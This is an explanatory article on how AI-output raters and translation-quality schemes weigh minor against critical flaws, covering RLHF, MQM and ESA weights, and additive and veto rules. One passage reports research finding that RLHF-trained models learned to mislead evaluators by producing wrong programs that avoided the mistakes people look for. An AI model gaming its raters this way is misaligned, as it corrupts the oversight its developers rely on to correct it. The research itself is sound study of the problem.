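# How raters weigh minor and critical flaws when judging AI output overall

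## Severity labels, overall ratings and rewards

Companies that build AI systems pay people, usually called raters or annotators, to judge what those systems write. A rater reads an answer and gives an *overall rating*, which can be a score, a rank, or a choice between two answers. Most answers have flaws, often several of unequal importance, so the rater has to combine them into one judgement. How raters do this matters because developers use the ratings to train their models.

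*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), a study from OpenAI, reproduces a request for a Python function that opens a file for the user but refuses any file outside a folder named /safedir. ChatGPT's answer looks tidy but fails to enforce that restriction, the only one the user asked for. The function checks whether the file's full path begins with "/safedir", so it would also open files in a folder named /safedir-private. It would also follow a symlink (a shortcut from one place in the file system to another) that sits inside the permitted folder and points out of it.

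A second, hypothetical answer checks the path properly but is untidy. It imports a module it never uses, names a variable "x", misspells a word in a comment, mixes two styles of quotation mark, has one line far over the usual width and computes the same value twice. A rater must say which of the two answers is better.

If one coding answer has six trivial faults and another has a single security hole, most programmers who know about the hole would choose the answer with the trivial faults. A rater who simply counts faults would choose the insecure answer, and so would one who counts a serious fault as five trivial ones, since six is still more than five. If the rater counts it as ten, the preference reverses. A rater who never notices the hole sees no fault in the insecure answer to weigh against the other's six.

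### From a list of flaws to a trained model

In many rating schemes, raters give each flaw a *severity label* that marks how serious it is. The names vary, but three levels recur. A minor flaw leaves the meaning or function of the output intact, like the misspelt comment. A major flaw changes the meaning or makes the output less usable. A critical flaw is serious enough that, under some schemes, it is grounds for rejecting the whole output, and a security reviewer might well put the faulty path check at this level. These labels don't determine how many minor flaws add up to a major one, if any number does. To reach an overall rating, raters have to decide that themselves or use a formula that sets it.

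Developers then use the ratings in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training method that Lambert (2025) describes in three steps in a textbook of the same name. Developers first train a language model on good examples of questions and answers, so that it responds to requests instead of merely continuing the text. Next they collect people's preferences between answers and use them to train a second model, the *reward model*, which gives any answer a single number for how good it is. Finally, the language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm uses only those scores to adjust the language model so that the kinds of answer that score well become more likely.

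Preference data captures very little of the rater's reasoning. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) notes that the datasets available for analysis typically contain the request, the candidate answers and a label for the preferred one, often with a timestamp. If a rater prefers a tidy function with a security hole to a secure one with six minor flaws, the reward model gets one more example in favour of tidy but insecure code. The data doesn't show whether the rater missed the hole or saw it and thought the six minor flaws were worse.

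Developers can hope that such slips average out over many raters. The standard method assumes something similar, treating disagreement between raters as noise around one fixed underlying preference. According to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), this works only if each person has a preference about the answer, the rating task captures it, and combining the ratings recovers the true signal. The paper argues that these conditions hold to varying degrees, and that some ratings express no prior preference.

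Flaws of mixed severity seem to be a hard case for all three conditions. A rater who has never considered how many style faults equal a security hole may have to decide on the spot. If some raters treat a security hole as disqualifying while others weigh it against tidiness, their disagreement comes from applying different rules rather than from noise, and the average may reflect a rule that none of them holds.

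### Why raters get lists of flaws

A rater can give a score without listing the errors, and for a long time this was normal. But people miss errors, especially in long or specialised outputs.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested human evaluators under time pressure. Evaluators had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was right, after seeing a model's choice and its argument. Computer science and electronics students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it and write their own tests. Correct verdicts earned more money. Even so, evaluators got about 41 to 43 percent of the passage questions and 31 percent of the programs wrong, where guessing would get half wrong. After RLHF, the error rates rose to between 48 and 59 percent on the passages and 46 percent on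 the programs, although the models had hardly become more accurate. The models were small even for 2024 and the time limits were tight, so these figures are a poor guide to how often a careful reviewer errs today. The mechanism still applies, though. The RLHF-trained models wrote programs that still failed but had fewer of the common mistakes people check for.

Spending a long time on a review does not ensure that reviewers find the flaws. The contractors whom McAleese and colleagues hired to review code had a median of five years' Python experience and spent around fifty minutes on each example, but they still missed many bugs that other contractors had planted. The researchers gave three reasons, in order of importance: the reviewers wrote short reviews, they sometimes lacked the necessary knowledge (of a particular software library, say), and some bugs were hard to find.

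In the rating exercise in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), evaluators sometimes rewarded fluency, length and apparent completeness, the same features that led them to miss factual errors. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors in Scholarly Question-Answering* (2026), ten domain experts assessed answers in their fields, and five raised the problem of plausible but false statements that would mislead non-experts, who often do the rating.

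One response is to use an *AI critic*, a model that lists the faults in another model's output for a human or machine judge. CriticGPT, the critic that McAleese and colleagues trained, attaches each comment to a quoted piece of the answer. AI critics are part of a wider research programme called *scalable oversight*, which covers methods that use AI to help people judge AI output correctly, including output they couldn't reliably judge alone. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, prefer the term "amplified oversight" because "scalable" can also mean oversight of a very large number of outputs.

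Human raters miss a lot, but they and AI raters get different things wrong, so there is something to gain from combining them. In a fact-checking study, Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind recruited people online, with no special skill in verification, to judge 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers. These people were right 75.1 percent of the time, while an AI rater with a search engine was right 87.7 percent of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI rater was least confident, the people's majority vote was right 71.3 percent of the time, against 60.5 percent for the AI. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes the evidence so far as mixed on whether particular forms of help deliver that gain.

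A critic also gives a rater who used to rely on a general impression a list of problems to check, sort by seriousness and somehow add up. In the file example, CriticGPT caught the faulty path check, but it also flagged two other possible security risks, that the function opens files only for reading and that it prints error messages which might expose sensitive details. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that the critic overstated these other issues. A rater who would have missed the hole now sees it, but among other complaints written in much the same tone of alarm. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) adds, from earlier work, that critics can invent problems.

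### Three questions about the same list

It is easy to run together three things when a rater reaches a surprising verdict.

How serious a flaw is depends on its setting. The path-check flaw is disastrous on a public server but hardly matters in a script that one person runs once on their own laptop. Judges can disagree about a flaw's severity before they weigh it in an overall rating. *Do Large Language Models Judge Error Severity Like Humans?* (2025) compared how people and language models score image descriptions that contain different kinds of error. Several of the models, including GPT-4o, penalised a wrong colour far less than people did.

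Two people may agree that the security hole is major and the other six faults are minor, and still disagree about which answer is better. One may add up penalties, while the other considers a function meant to keep people out of certain files worthless if it lets them in, however clean the rest of the code is. The right rule plausibly depends on how the output will be used, which is a reason to record the flaws separately from the score. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) argue for this in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, a Google study of machine translation. In their view, every score or ranking implicitly depends on someone having identified errors, and once those errors are written down, different users can derive different scores from the same list according to what they care about.

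Only data can show how raters combine severity labels into an overall rating. Raters may follow the rule in their instructions, apply one of their own, or form an impression first and fit the list of flaws to it. To find out, a researcher needs a rater's list of labeled flaws and an overall rating that the same rater gave freely. Preference datasets rarely contain both.

When a developer finds that raters keep choosing insecure code, the right fix depends on the cause. If raters consider the security flaw minor, the developer needs to define severity more clearly. If they rate it major but let six small faults outweigh it, the definitions are fine and the rule for combining flaws is the problem. If the written rule is sensible but raters ignore it, rewriting it will achieve little. If they never noticed the flaw, they need help finding it.

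### Two schemes from machine translation

The best measurements of this come from machine translation, where researchers have long paid people to mark errors by severity and have published large amounts of the resulting data. Most of these measurements use one of two schemes.

Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM) came out of two European Union projects that ran between 2012 and 2018. In the version that Freitag and colleagues adapted for research, professional translators read a translation with the whole document in view and highlight each error, up to five in a segment. They give every error a category, such as mistranslation or punctuation, and a severity: major, minor, or neutral for a matter of taste that doesn't lower the score. A fixed formula then computes the score from the marked errors, normally counting each major error as much as five minor ones. The translators aren't asked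 to rate the translation overall.

In Error Span Annotation (ESA), the rater sets the overall score directly. Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024), in *Error Span Annotation*, designed it as a middle way between MQM, which is slow and needs trained experts, and asking only for a score, which is cheaper but gives noisier results. The rater highlights each problem and labels it minor or major, without assigning a category. Then, with the highlights still visible, the rater scores the whole segment on a slider from 0 (no meaning preserved) to 100 (perfect meaning and grammar).

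Under MQM, researchers choose the weights, so the scores can't be used to learn how the translators would have weighed the errors themselves. Under ESA, the same person lists the errors and gives the overall score, so a researcher can estimate the weights that best reproduce the scores. ESA raters have also just searched the text for errors, and Kocmi and colleagues intend that search to shape the score. ESA raters are therefore fairly similar to raters who have a critic's list in hand, and less similar to people who read two chatbot answers and pick one.

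Translation is an imperfect stand-in for code in a way that matters for the file example. A translation usually gets worse by degrees, and a reader can still use one with a mistranslated phrase in it, but some software faults defeat the purpose of the whole program. Neither ESA nor the MQM version of Freitag and colleagues has a critical level. Freitag and colleagues dropped it because they expected raters to draw the line between major and critical too subjectively. These schemes can therefore give good evidence about how raters weigh minor flaws against major ones, but much less about flaws that some people think nothing else can make up for.

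## Rules for combining flaws into one score

Answer A, the untidy file function, has six minor flaws. Answer B, the insecure one, has one major flaw if the faulty path check counts as major. The two are otherwise equally good, so the rule for combining flaws into a score determines which gets the better overall rating.

### Adding up penalties

Most translation scorecards use the *additive rule*. Each severity has a fixed penalty, called its weight, and the score is minus the sum of the penalties:

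score = −(minor weight × minor flaws + major weight × major flaws + critical weight × critical flaws)

An answer without flaws scores 0, and each flaw subtracts its weight. MQM usually gives a minor flaw a weight of 1 and a major flaw a weight of 5. Freitag and colleagues adopted these weights after testing how stably different weights ranked translation systems. With these weights, answer A, which has six minor flaws, scores −6, and answer B, which has one major flaw, scores −5, so B ranks slightly higher. If a major flaw has a weight of 10 instead, B scores −10 and A ranks higher.

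The two answers tie when a major flaw weighs six times as much as a minor one. B wins below this break-even ratio and A wins above it, so a rater who adds penalties and picks A must be using a ratio above six. For any pair like this, the break-even ratio is the number of extra minor flaws in one answer divided by the number of extra major flaws in the other. For example, ten extra minor flaws against two extra major ones would tie at five. With enough choices between such pairs, a researcher could closely estimate the rater's ratio, provided the rater really is adding penalties.

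Several schemes in use count a major error as fewer than six minor ones, so B would win under all of them. *A Bayesian approach to translators' reliability assessment* (2022) draws on more than 74,000 reviewed jobs at the company Translated, where a major error counts as two minor ones. *Evaluation of translation assignments* (2024), from the European Parliament's Directorate-General for Translation, sets penalties of 50 points for a minor error, 150 for a major one and 1,500 for a critical one, so a major error counts as three minor ones and a critical error as thirty.

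Some schemes space the penalties more evenly. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes an automatic system that rates each error from 1, for a slight change of wording, to 4, for a distortion that leaves the translation unfaithful. The score is the negative sum of the ratings, so errors rated 2, 1 and 3 give −6. An error that misleads the reader is rated 3 and lowers the score as much as three slight changes of wording. Lommel, Gladkoff and colleagues recommend in *The Multi-Range Theory of Translation Quality Measurement* (2024) that penalties grow exponentially with severity, because risk does. The default MQM weights are 0, 1, 5 and 25 for neutral, minor, major and critical errors.

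A scorecard can also weight the type of error, so severity alone doesn't determine the penalty. *Automatic Calculation & Follow-Up Stage* (2025), a guide to MQM scoring, works through an example in which a translation has three minor errors of one type, seven minor errors of another, and two major errors of a type that counts double. The minor errors add 3 and 7 penalty points. The two major errors, at 5 points each and doubled for their type, add 20, for a total of 30. Lommel and colleagues suggest raising the weight of accuracy errors in legal texts and of style errors in marketing copy. With such weights, a minor style error can carry a larger penalty than a minor accuracy error.

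### Averages, worst flaws and vetoes

A rater might instead score an output as minus the average penalty of its flaws. At a ratio of 1:5, A scores −1 and B scores −5, so A wins.

If B gains four minor flaws, its total penalty rises from 5 to 9, but its average severity falls from 5 to 1.8 because it now has five flaws. A rater who averages would therefore score B higher even though it has become worse. The average also does not change with the number of minor flaws in A, since sixty would average 1 just as six do. Averaging is a poor rule for a scorecard, although people do seem to average in some judgement experiments.

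Kim (2025), in *RUBRIC-MQM*, compared averaging with summing by having a language model score each error in a translated sentence out of 100, combining the scores each way, and comparing the results with human ratings of the sentence. An average had the highest Pearson correlation (0.351), which measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, while a sum had the highest Spearman correlation (0.352), which compares only their order. The best average used GPT-4o mini and the best sum used GPT-4o, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the rule. The sentences were also human reference translations in one language pair, and they probably contain few serious errors.

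Under a *worst-flaw rule*, the score is minus the penalty for the most serious flaw. A scores −1 and B scores −5, whether or not B has the four extra minor flaws. *Non-Linear Scoring Model for Translation Quality Evaluation* (Gladkoff, Han and Gasova, 2025) describes a similar rule in usability testing, where one "catastrophic" problem overrides many small ones. Unlike averaging, the worst-flaw rule never raises a score when flaws are added, but it gives an answer with one major flaw the same score as an answer with ten.

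A *veto rule* rejects any output that has a flaw of a given severity, and another rule scores the rest. A veto on major flaws rejects B, so A wins, but a veto on only critical flaws rejects neither answer.

A cap limits how much an answer can lose. If the penalties add up to more than the cap, the score is minus the cap. Otherwise, it is minus their sum. Kim describes a cap of 25 in the version of MQM that researchers use at WMT, the annual machine translation conference, so a sentence can lose at most 25 points, the penalty for five major errors. That cap doesn't change the scores of A and B, but a cap of 5 would make them tie.

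| Rule | A: six minor flaws | B: one major flaw | B with four minor flaws added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive, 1:5 | −6 | −5 | −9 |
| Additive, 1:10 | −6 | −10 | −14 |
| Average severity, 1:5 | −1 | −5 | −1.8 |
| Worst flaw, 1:5 | −1 | −5 | −5 |
| Veto on major flaws, otherwise additive at 1:5 | −6 | rejected | rejected |
| Additive at 1:5, capped at 25 | −6 | −5 | −9 |
| Additive at 1:5, capped at 5 | −5 | −5 | −5 |

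B beats A only when penalties are added and a critical flaw counts less than six times as much as a minor one. Once B picks up the extra minor flaws, A has only two more minor flaws than B, so the additive break-even ratio falls from six to two.

### Longer answers collect more flaws

Under the additive rule, repeating a text doubles its penalty even though the translation is no worse. Kocmi and colleagues give the example of a translation with two major errors, which scores −10. If the passage and its translation appear twice, the score falls to −20. The score also has no lower limit, so it can keep falling as a text gets longer. This is one reason ESA relies on the rater's own score instead of a sum.

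The usual remedy is to divide by length. Translated reports the number of errors per thousand words, with major errors counted twice. *LQM* (2026), a scheme that sorts translation errors by linguistic level, uses a formula that runs from 0 to 100:

score = max(0, 100 × (1 − sum of penalties / number of words))

A 20-word sentence with one major error loses 5/20 of the total and scores 75. With four major errors it scores 0, and with ten it still scores 0 because the formula does not go below zero. One critical error, which has a weight of 25, also reduces a 20-word sentence's score to 0.

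The European Parliament's formula divides the error penalty by the number of characters in the sample, counting any sample shorter than 1,500 characters as 1,500. Without that minimum, a two-line text would lose a large share of its marks for one minor error. For an error type with a weight of 1, the formula deducts about 3 marks out of 100 for a minor error in a minimum-size sample, 10 for a major error, and all 100 for a critical error. In a sample of 6,000 characters, it deducts 25 for the same critical error.

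Dividing by length shrinks the penalty for a serious flaw as the text around it grows. This makes sense for spelling mistakes, which annoy readers roughly in proportion to how often they appear. It makes much less sense for the faulty path check, which lets people reach files outside the permitted folder however many correct lines surround it. Padding also lowers the penalty. A 300-word answer with one major flaw has about 17 penalty points per thousand words, and adding 300 flawless but unnecessary words cuts that to about 8.

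Caps limit how much a long or very bad passage can affect an average over many passages, but they also hide differences among the worst outputs. With a cap of 25, a sentence with five major errors scores the same as one with eight. Both score the same as a sentence that Freitag and colleagues' raters label a "non-translation", which has a weight of 25 and is used for text too garbled to pick out individual errors.

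*MQM Terminology*, from the web standards body W3C, includes an option for counting repeated instances of the same error at a reduced rate. If a translator misspells a company's name the same way twelve times, the scorecard can count this as fewer than twelve full errors. But a reader still sees the wrong name twelve times, so the reduced count reflects the translator's mistake better than the reader's experience.

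### Scoring models for different lengths

Dividing by length assumes that people tolerate errors in proportion to the size of the text. A large buyer of translations, quoted by Lommel and colleagues, reported that its evaluators tolerated proportionally fewer errors in longer samples. They would fail a one-page sample for one major mistranslation and a seven-page sample for three or four, whereas a proportional rule would require seven. To them the formula seemed too harsh on short samples and too lenient on long ones. Lommel and colleagues attribute this to priming, in which readers who have noticed errors become more alert to further ones.

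Their multi-range theory uses a different method for each range of sample sizes. For medium samples it keeps the additive rule and divides by length, and the number of penalty points allowed depends on how the text will be used. A buyer of legal translation might accept 5 points per thousand words, while a buyer of user-to-user technical help might accept 28. Lommel and colleagues also describe a calibrated version that spreads out the narrow band of passing scores. If a buyer accepts 20 points per thousand words, the raw pass mark is 98 out of 100. Calibration can move this to 85 by multiplying the points per thousand words by 15/20 and subtracting the result from 100, so a text with 15.6 points per thousand words goes from 98.44 to 88.3. This makes the scores easier to read but does not change which texts pass.

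For long samples the theory replaces the fixed allowance with a curve. Gladkoff and colleagues write the number of penalty points that a text of x words may have as:

E(x) = a × ln(1 + b × x)

The function ln is the natural logarithm, which rises quickly at first and then flattens. The constant a sets the overall tolerance, and b sets how soon the curve bends. Two judgements from a client determine both constants. For instance, if the client accepts 5 points in 1,000 words and 2 points in 250 words, then a = 3.688 and b = 0.00288. A text of 3,000 words may then have about 8.4 points, where a proportional rule would allow 15. In a marketing example from Lommel and colleagues, human reviewers rejected a 5,000-word translation with 23 minor errors, which passed under the proportional rule but exceeded the curve's limit of 16.

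There is little evidence for the curve. Gladkoff and colleagues asked quality managers at three large companies how many minor errors they would accept in texts of various lengths, and told them not to calculate. They report the fit for one company, whose manager accepted two errors in two pages, three in three, four in four, five in five, six in seven, seven in ten and eight in twenty. The accepted number is exactly proportional to length up to five pages and grows more slowly after that. The curve fits these seven points far better than a straight line does, but seven answers from one company can't establish a general law. Gladkoff and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is small and that they collected stated tolerances rather than blind ratings. Gladkoff and Gasova also helped write the multi-range theory, so the two papers aren't independent evidence.

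A curved allowance also makes the verdict depend on how an evaluator divides the text. With the constants above, a 2,000-word translation can have up to about 7 points and still pass, while each of its 1,000-word halves can have up to 5. If each half has 4 points, both halves pass, but the whole translation fails because it has 8.

For samples under about 250 words, both papers advise against scoring and recommend statistical quality control, a method from factory inspection that estimates the risk of accepting a bad batch or rejecting a good one instead of grading the individual sample. Many chatbot answers are this short, but Lommel and colleagues make an exception when the evaluator checks the whole text, as a rater of a chatbot answer normally does. Their other concern still applies to these answers. Trained linguists tend to agree about large samples but often disagree about single sentences,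 including how severe an error is.

### Flaws that nothing can make up for

Psychologists who study decisions call a rule *compensatory* when a strength in one respect can make up for a weakness in another. The additive rule is compensatory, since avoiding enough minor flaws makes up for one major flaw. A veto is *non-compensatory*, because nothing else about an answer can make up for the forbidden flaw.

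The best-known non-compensatory rule is the conjunctive rule, which accepts only options that meet a minimum on every criterion. *Situational Influences on Nonlinear Information Processing* (Ogilvie, 1978), a psychology thesis, credits the psychologist Hillel Einhorn with proposing it in 1970 as an alternative to linear models, which add up weighted criteria. Earlier research had found that linear models approximated people's judgements well in many settings and had rarely found support for other strategies. Einhorn showed that the conjunctive rule was more appropriate when wrongly accepting an option had serious consequences.

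A disjunctive rule is looser than a conjunctive one because it accepts an option that does well enough on any one criterion. *Probabilistic Subset Conjunction* describes a more general rule that accepts an option if it meets some minimum number of criteria. That minimum is one for the disjunctive rule and all of them for the conjunctive rule. Suppose a scorecard requires no critical flaws, at most two major ones and at most ten minor ones. If an answer needs to meet only two of these three conditions, it can pass with a critical flaw, so a critical flaw is a veto only if the answer must meet all three.

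Non-compensatory rules can also work in stages. In *elimination by aspects*, a model of choice that Amos Tversky published in 1972, a person picks an important feature, drops every option that lacks it, and repeats this with other features until one option remains. A programmer choosing between the two file functions might first drop any that opens files outside the folder, and compare tidiness only if both remain.

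An additive rule can also rank every answer with a major flaw below every answer without one, if it weights major flaws heavily enough. If no answer can have more than ten minor flaws, a ratio of eleven to one is enough. Freitag and colleagues' scheme comes close within a single segment. Raters mark at most five errors per segment, so a segment with only minor errors loses at most 5 points, the same as one major error. Raters could mark all six of Answer A's minor flaws only if the flaws fell in at least two segments.

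Different rules can produce similar ratings, which makes it hard to infer a rater's rule from their ratings. According to *Probabilistic Subset Conjunction*, a standard statistical model that adds up weighted factors can fit people's accept-or-reject decisions well and still give weights that don't reflect how they decided. A researcher might estimate that a rater counts a major flaw as eight minor ones when the rater actually rejects any output in which they notice a major flaw but occasionally misses one.

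Many translation scorecards automatically fail a translation for a single critical error, as Lommel and colleagues report. Other schemes only give critical errors a large penalty. *Specification-Aware Machine Translation and Evaluation for Purpose Alignment* (2025) assigns each one 100 penalty points before category weights and adds these to the points for other errors. Whether that is enough to fail a translation depends on the pass mark that the project sets. In the European Parliament's scheme, a critical error that lowers a minimum-size sample's mark to 0 would lower the mark of a sample ten times as long to 90, if that sample had no other errors.

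Zainaldin, Pattison and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language*, applied both a weighted score and a veto to the same ratings. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro produced 60 translations of passages by the ancient Greek physician Galen. At least two experts reviewed each translation and settled every disagreement by discussion. The researchers scored each passage out of 100, weighting its errors 1, 5 or 25 and adjusting for length, and passed those that scored at least 87. They then failed any passage with a critical error, whatever its score.

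The veto cut the pass rate from 96.7 to 86.7 percent for a philosophical work that scholars had already translated into English, and from 63.3 to 43.3 percent for a book of drug recipes that had no scholarly English translation. Nine translations changed from pass to fail. They could pass without the veto because one critical error in a 215-word passage, about the length of these, deducts only 25/215 of the total, or 11.6 points, so an otherwise flawless passage scores 88.4.

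The veto also removed the gap between the models on the drug recipes. Under the score alone, Claude passed seven of ten passages and ChatGPT passed five, but with the veto each passed four. With ten passages per model, these differences are too small to support strong conclusions about the models. The pass mark is also partly subjective, since the researchers set it after looking at the scores.

Zainaldin and colleagues think the right rule depends on the reader. A reader who doesn't know Greek can't tell which sentence is wrong and may have to distrust the whole passage, so the veto suits them. An expert who can find and fix one bad term may still find the rest very useful, so the additive score may suit them better.

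The same reasoning applies to other kinds of output. A veto is rational when the flaw makes the rest of the answer worthless, because then avoiding minor flaws adds no value. The path check on a public server is an example. A veto can also be rational when the flaw is only suspected, if the possible loss is large. If using a sound answer gains V and using a flawed one loses L, accepting the answer is worthwhile only when the chance of the flaw is below V/(V + L). If the loss is 99 times the gain, it is rational to reject any answer with more than a 1% chance of the flaw.

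A veto loses useful information when a serious flaw is easy to fix. A programmer who knows about the faulty path check could correct it in a few lines and might prefer that function to a safe but muddled one that needs rewriting. A veto also gives the same verdict to outputs of very different quality. In the Galen study, the veto failed passages with one isolated critical error along with a ChatGPT passage that had thirteen and scored 0. If every candidate has a critical flaw, a veto provides no basis for choosing among them.

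Veto rules also fail long outputs more often than short ones. If every thousand words independently had a 5 percent chance of containing a critical flaw, 95 percent of thousand-word texts would pass but only about 60 percent of ten-thousand-word texts would. Lommel and colleagues point out that errors in real texts aren't independent, so the true drop would differ. Under a veto rule, a rater can turn a pass into a fail by wrongly marking one flaw as critical, while under an additive rule the same mistake only takes some points off the score.

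## How severity definitions and rater instructions set the weights

Raters usually choose a label for a flaw, not its penalty. Whoever wrote the scheme has usually already set the penalty for each label, the number of labels and the number of flaws a rater may mark. A rater who follows the instructions carefully can therefore favour the insecure file function without ever comparing a security hole with untidiness.

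### Where the five-to-one ratio comes from

The usual MQM ratio comes from a ranking test by Freitag and colleagues. They used errors that professional translators had marked in ten sets of English-to-German translations and ten sets of Chinese-to-English ones, some by machines and some by people. They fixed the weight of a minor error at 1 and tried weights for a major error from 1 to 10, which was the weight the MQM standard recommended at the time. For each weight, they recalculated the ranking on many random samples of the same data to see how stable it was. A weight of 5 gave the best balance between a stable ranking and clear gaps between the systems.

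That is a sensible aim for a competition, whose organisers want the same winner if they repeat the exercise on other sentences. But it is not evidence that readers mind one mistranslation as much as five awkward phrases, because the test did not use readers' preferences.

The published figures suggest why a middling weight did well. In Chinese to English, penalties for minor errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 points per segment across the sets of translations, while penalties for major errors ranged from 2.71 to 5.08. Minor errors did little to separate the systems, so a low weight on major errors would have made the ranking less clear. A very high weight is probably also a problem when major errors are rare, because a handful of them could decide the ranking. In English to German, they made up 12 percent of all errors.

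The exact ratio hardly mattered for most systems, since ranking them on major errors alone gave almost the same order as the full score, but it did matter for close pairs. In English to German, eTranslation lost 1.18 points per segment to major errors and 1.16 to minor ones, while Tencent's system lost 1.15 and 1.22, which put eTranslation narrowly ahead. On these rounded figures, the two would tie at a ratio of roughly ten, and Tencent's system would lead at any higher ratio. Someone comparing two chatbot answers has only two lists of flaws, rather than thousands of segments to average over, so the ratio can easily decide the result.

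Minor punctuation errors have a weight of only 0.1, so fifty of them equal one major error. Punctuation made up a fifth of the errors raters marked in English to German but less than 2 percent of the penalty points of the machine translations. Freitag and colleagues give two reasons for the low weight. Software can easily correct such errors, and professional translators tend to treat them as insignificant for the score even when they have to mark them. A missing comma that changes the meaning is still a major error and adds 5 penalty points.

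A similar exception for code would reverse the verdict on the two file functions. Two of the six minor flaws in answer A, the mixed quotation marks and the overlong line, are formatting problems that a tool can fix. With a deduction of 0.1 points for each, A loses 4.2 points instead of 6 and beats answer B, which loses 5 for its one major flaw.

Freitag and colleagues limited raters to five errors per segment to temper the effect of long segments, and this limit also affects the weights. Raters who find more than five errors mark only the five most severe, so minor errors have no weight in a segment with five major ones. Raters must also mark each error individually, so two separate mistranslated words carry a penalty of 10 points. But if a single stretch of text is both mistranslated and misspelt, they mark only the more severe error, and the penalty is 5.

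### What a critical error costs

Freitag and colleagues dropped the critical level partly because a critical error is defined as one that does disproportionate harm in a particular application, and they were evaluating translation in general. The MQM standard they started from gave critical errors a weight of 100, ten times that of a major error. The weight is 25 in MQM's later defaults.

Some researchers still use the critical level. *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026), a study of specialised translation, keeps it at the default weight of 25 and defines a critical error as one that makes the content completely false or unusable. This is a demanding definition, since a translation can contain a dangerous mistake and still be mostly true.

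In other schemes, the critical label doesn't affect the score. Under the rules for WMT's evaluation task (WMT, 2025), critical errors count as major ones, at 5 points each. The total has no limit, unlike in the version Kim describes, which has a cap of 25. An untranslated segment gets a fixed score of −25. A segment with six major errors scores −30, so a system can lose fewer points by leaving a difficult passage untranslated than by translating it badly.

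WMT (2026) classes errors as either minor or major. In one of its tasks, teams submit lists of errors their software found. The organisers score each list by starting at 100 and subtracting 10 points for every major error and 2.5 for every minor one, with a minimum score of 0. A single major error that covers the whole segment also brings the score to 0. Human raters don't use these weights.

The table's last column shows how many minor flaws it takes to match the weight of the faulty path check if a security reviewer considers it critical. Where a scheme has no critical level, the reviewer has to label the flaw major.

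| Scheme | Minor | Major | Critical | Minor flaws that match one critical flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MQM standard, as summarised by Freitag and colleagues | 1 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| Later MQM defaults, from Lommel and colleagues | 1 | 5 | 25 | 25 |
| *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* | 1 | 5 | 25 | 25 |
| Freitag and colleagues | 1 | 5 | no such level | 5 |
| WMT, 2025 rules | 1 | 5 | counts as major | 5 |
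| WMT, 2026 conversion | 2.5 | 10 | no such level | 4 |

Answer A, with six minor flaws, beats the insecure answer B under the first three schemes and loses to it under the last three.

The 2026 conversion also fits poorly with the scale that human raters use. *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) describes the new form of ESA that WMT chose for that year. Raters see several translations of the same document side by side and score each one in steps of five points. In the scale's written descriptions, scores from 85 to 100 are for a translation that transfers the meaning completely, reads perfectly naturally and needs little or no proofreading, while scores from 65 to 80 allow minor inaccuracies and some awkwardness.

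The conversion formula gives a translation with one major error a score of 90, which falls in the band for complete transfer of meaning. But a major error is defined as one that confuses or misrepresents the meaning. A rater who takes the band descriptions literally can't give that translation more than 80, so the error lowers the score by at least 20 points, twice the formula's deduction. Read literally, the top band also excludes a translation with one awkward phrase, although raters may well be less strict about that.

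In another of the 2026 tasks, WMT (2026) asks software to find segments that need no correction. It uses the same human ratings, but counts a segment as free of errors only if the human score is at least 85 and the rater has marked no errors. A single minor error, which lowers the score by 2.5 points under the conversion formula, therefore disqualifies the segment. This suits the task's purpose of finding text that a company can publish without anyone checking it first.

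### The line between minor and major

With the weights fixed, the penalty for a flaw depends heavily on whether the rater calls it minor or major. The 2026 WMT guidelines define a minor error as an imperfection that leaves the core message intact, such as awkward phrasing, and list confusing wording as an example of a major error. Most awkward sentences are at least slightly confusing, so a rater could often choose either label, and the choice changes the penalty fourfold. AI judges now use the same distinction. The judge prompt in *North Small Translate* (2026), a paper on a translation model from the company Cohere, defines the two levels in almost the same words.

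Definitions also differ on whether a minor flaw can make a text harder to read. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026), minor errors include those that make a text harder to read without seriously distorting its essential information. In *Machine Translation and Post-Editing*, an error is minor only if it affects neither readability nor comprehension. A clumsy sentence that people have to read twice is therefore minor under the first definition but more severe under the second, where the penalty for the next level up is five times as large.

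Freitag and colleagues define severity by an error's position as well as its effect on meaning. An error can be major because it appears "in a visible or important part of the content", so a spelling mistake could lower the score by 1 point in the ninth paragraph and by 5 in the headline.

*SITAR* (2026), a scheme for speech recognition, places an error in its top severity level if it affects the intended outcome, such as the judgement someone should make or the action they should take. The instructions discourage annotators from judging severity by the number of changed words or by how fluent the result sounds, because a short change can alter what a person has to do while a longer one can leave it unchanged. Part of the fault in the file function is one missing slash, so a rater who went by the size of the mistake would badly underrate it. Annotators in *SITAR* also judged each error in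 a version of the text where the others had been corrected. Each label therefore reflects only one error, but this method can't capture two errors that are harmless separately and harmful together.

Some schemes start with more severity levels and merge them. According to *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task*, the WMT guidelines for human raters describe four degrees of severity, of which the lower two correspond to minor and the upper two to major. This scale is hard to confirm from WMT itself. Its overview of the 2026 tasks (WMT (2026)) names only major and minor as the human labels it judges submissions against. Zouhar and colleagues also name only these two in their account of the rating method, and *Pearmut* (Zouhar and Kocmi, 2026), a paper on the software that the raters use, lists the same two for MQM. The four degrees may come from the separate annotation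 instructions that WMT offers to participants.

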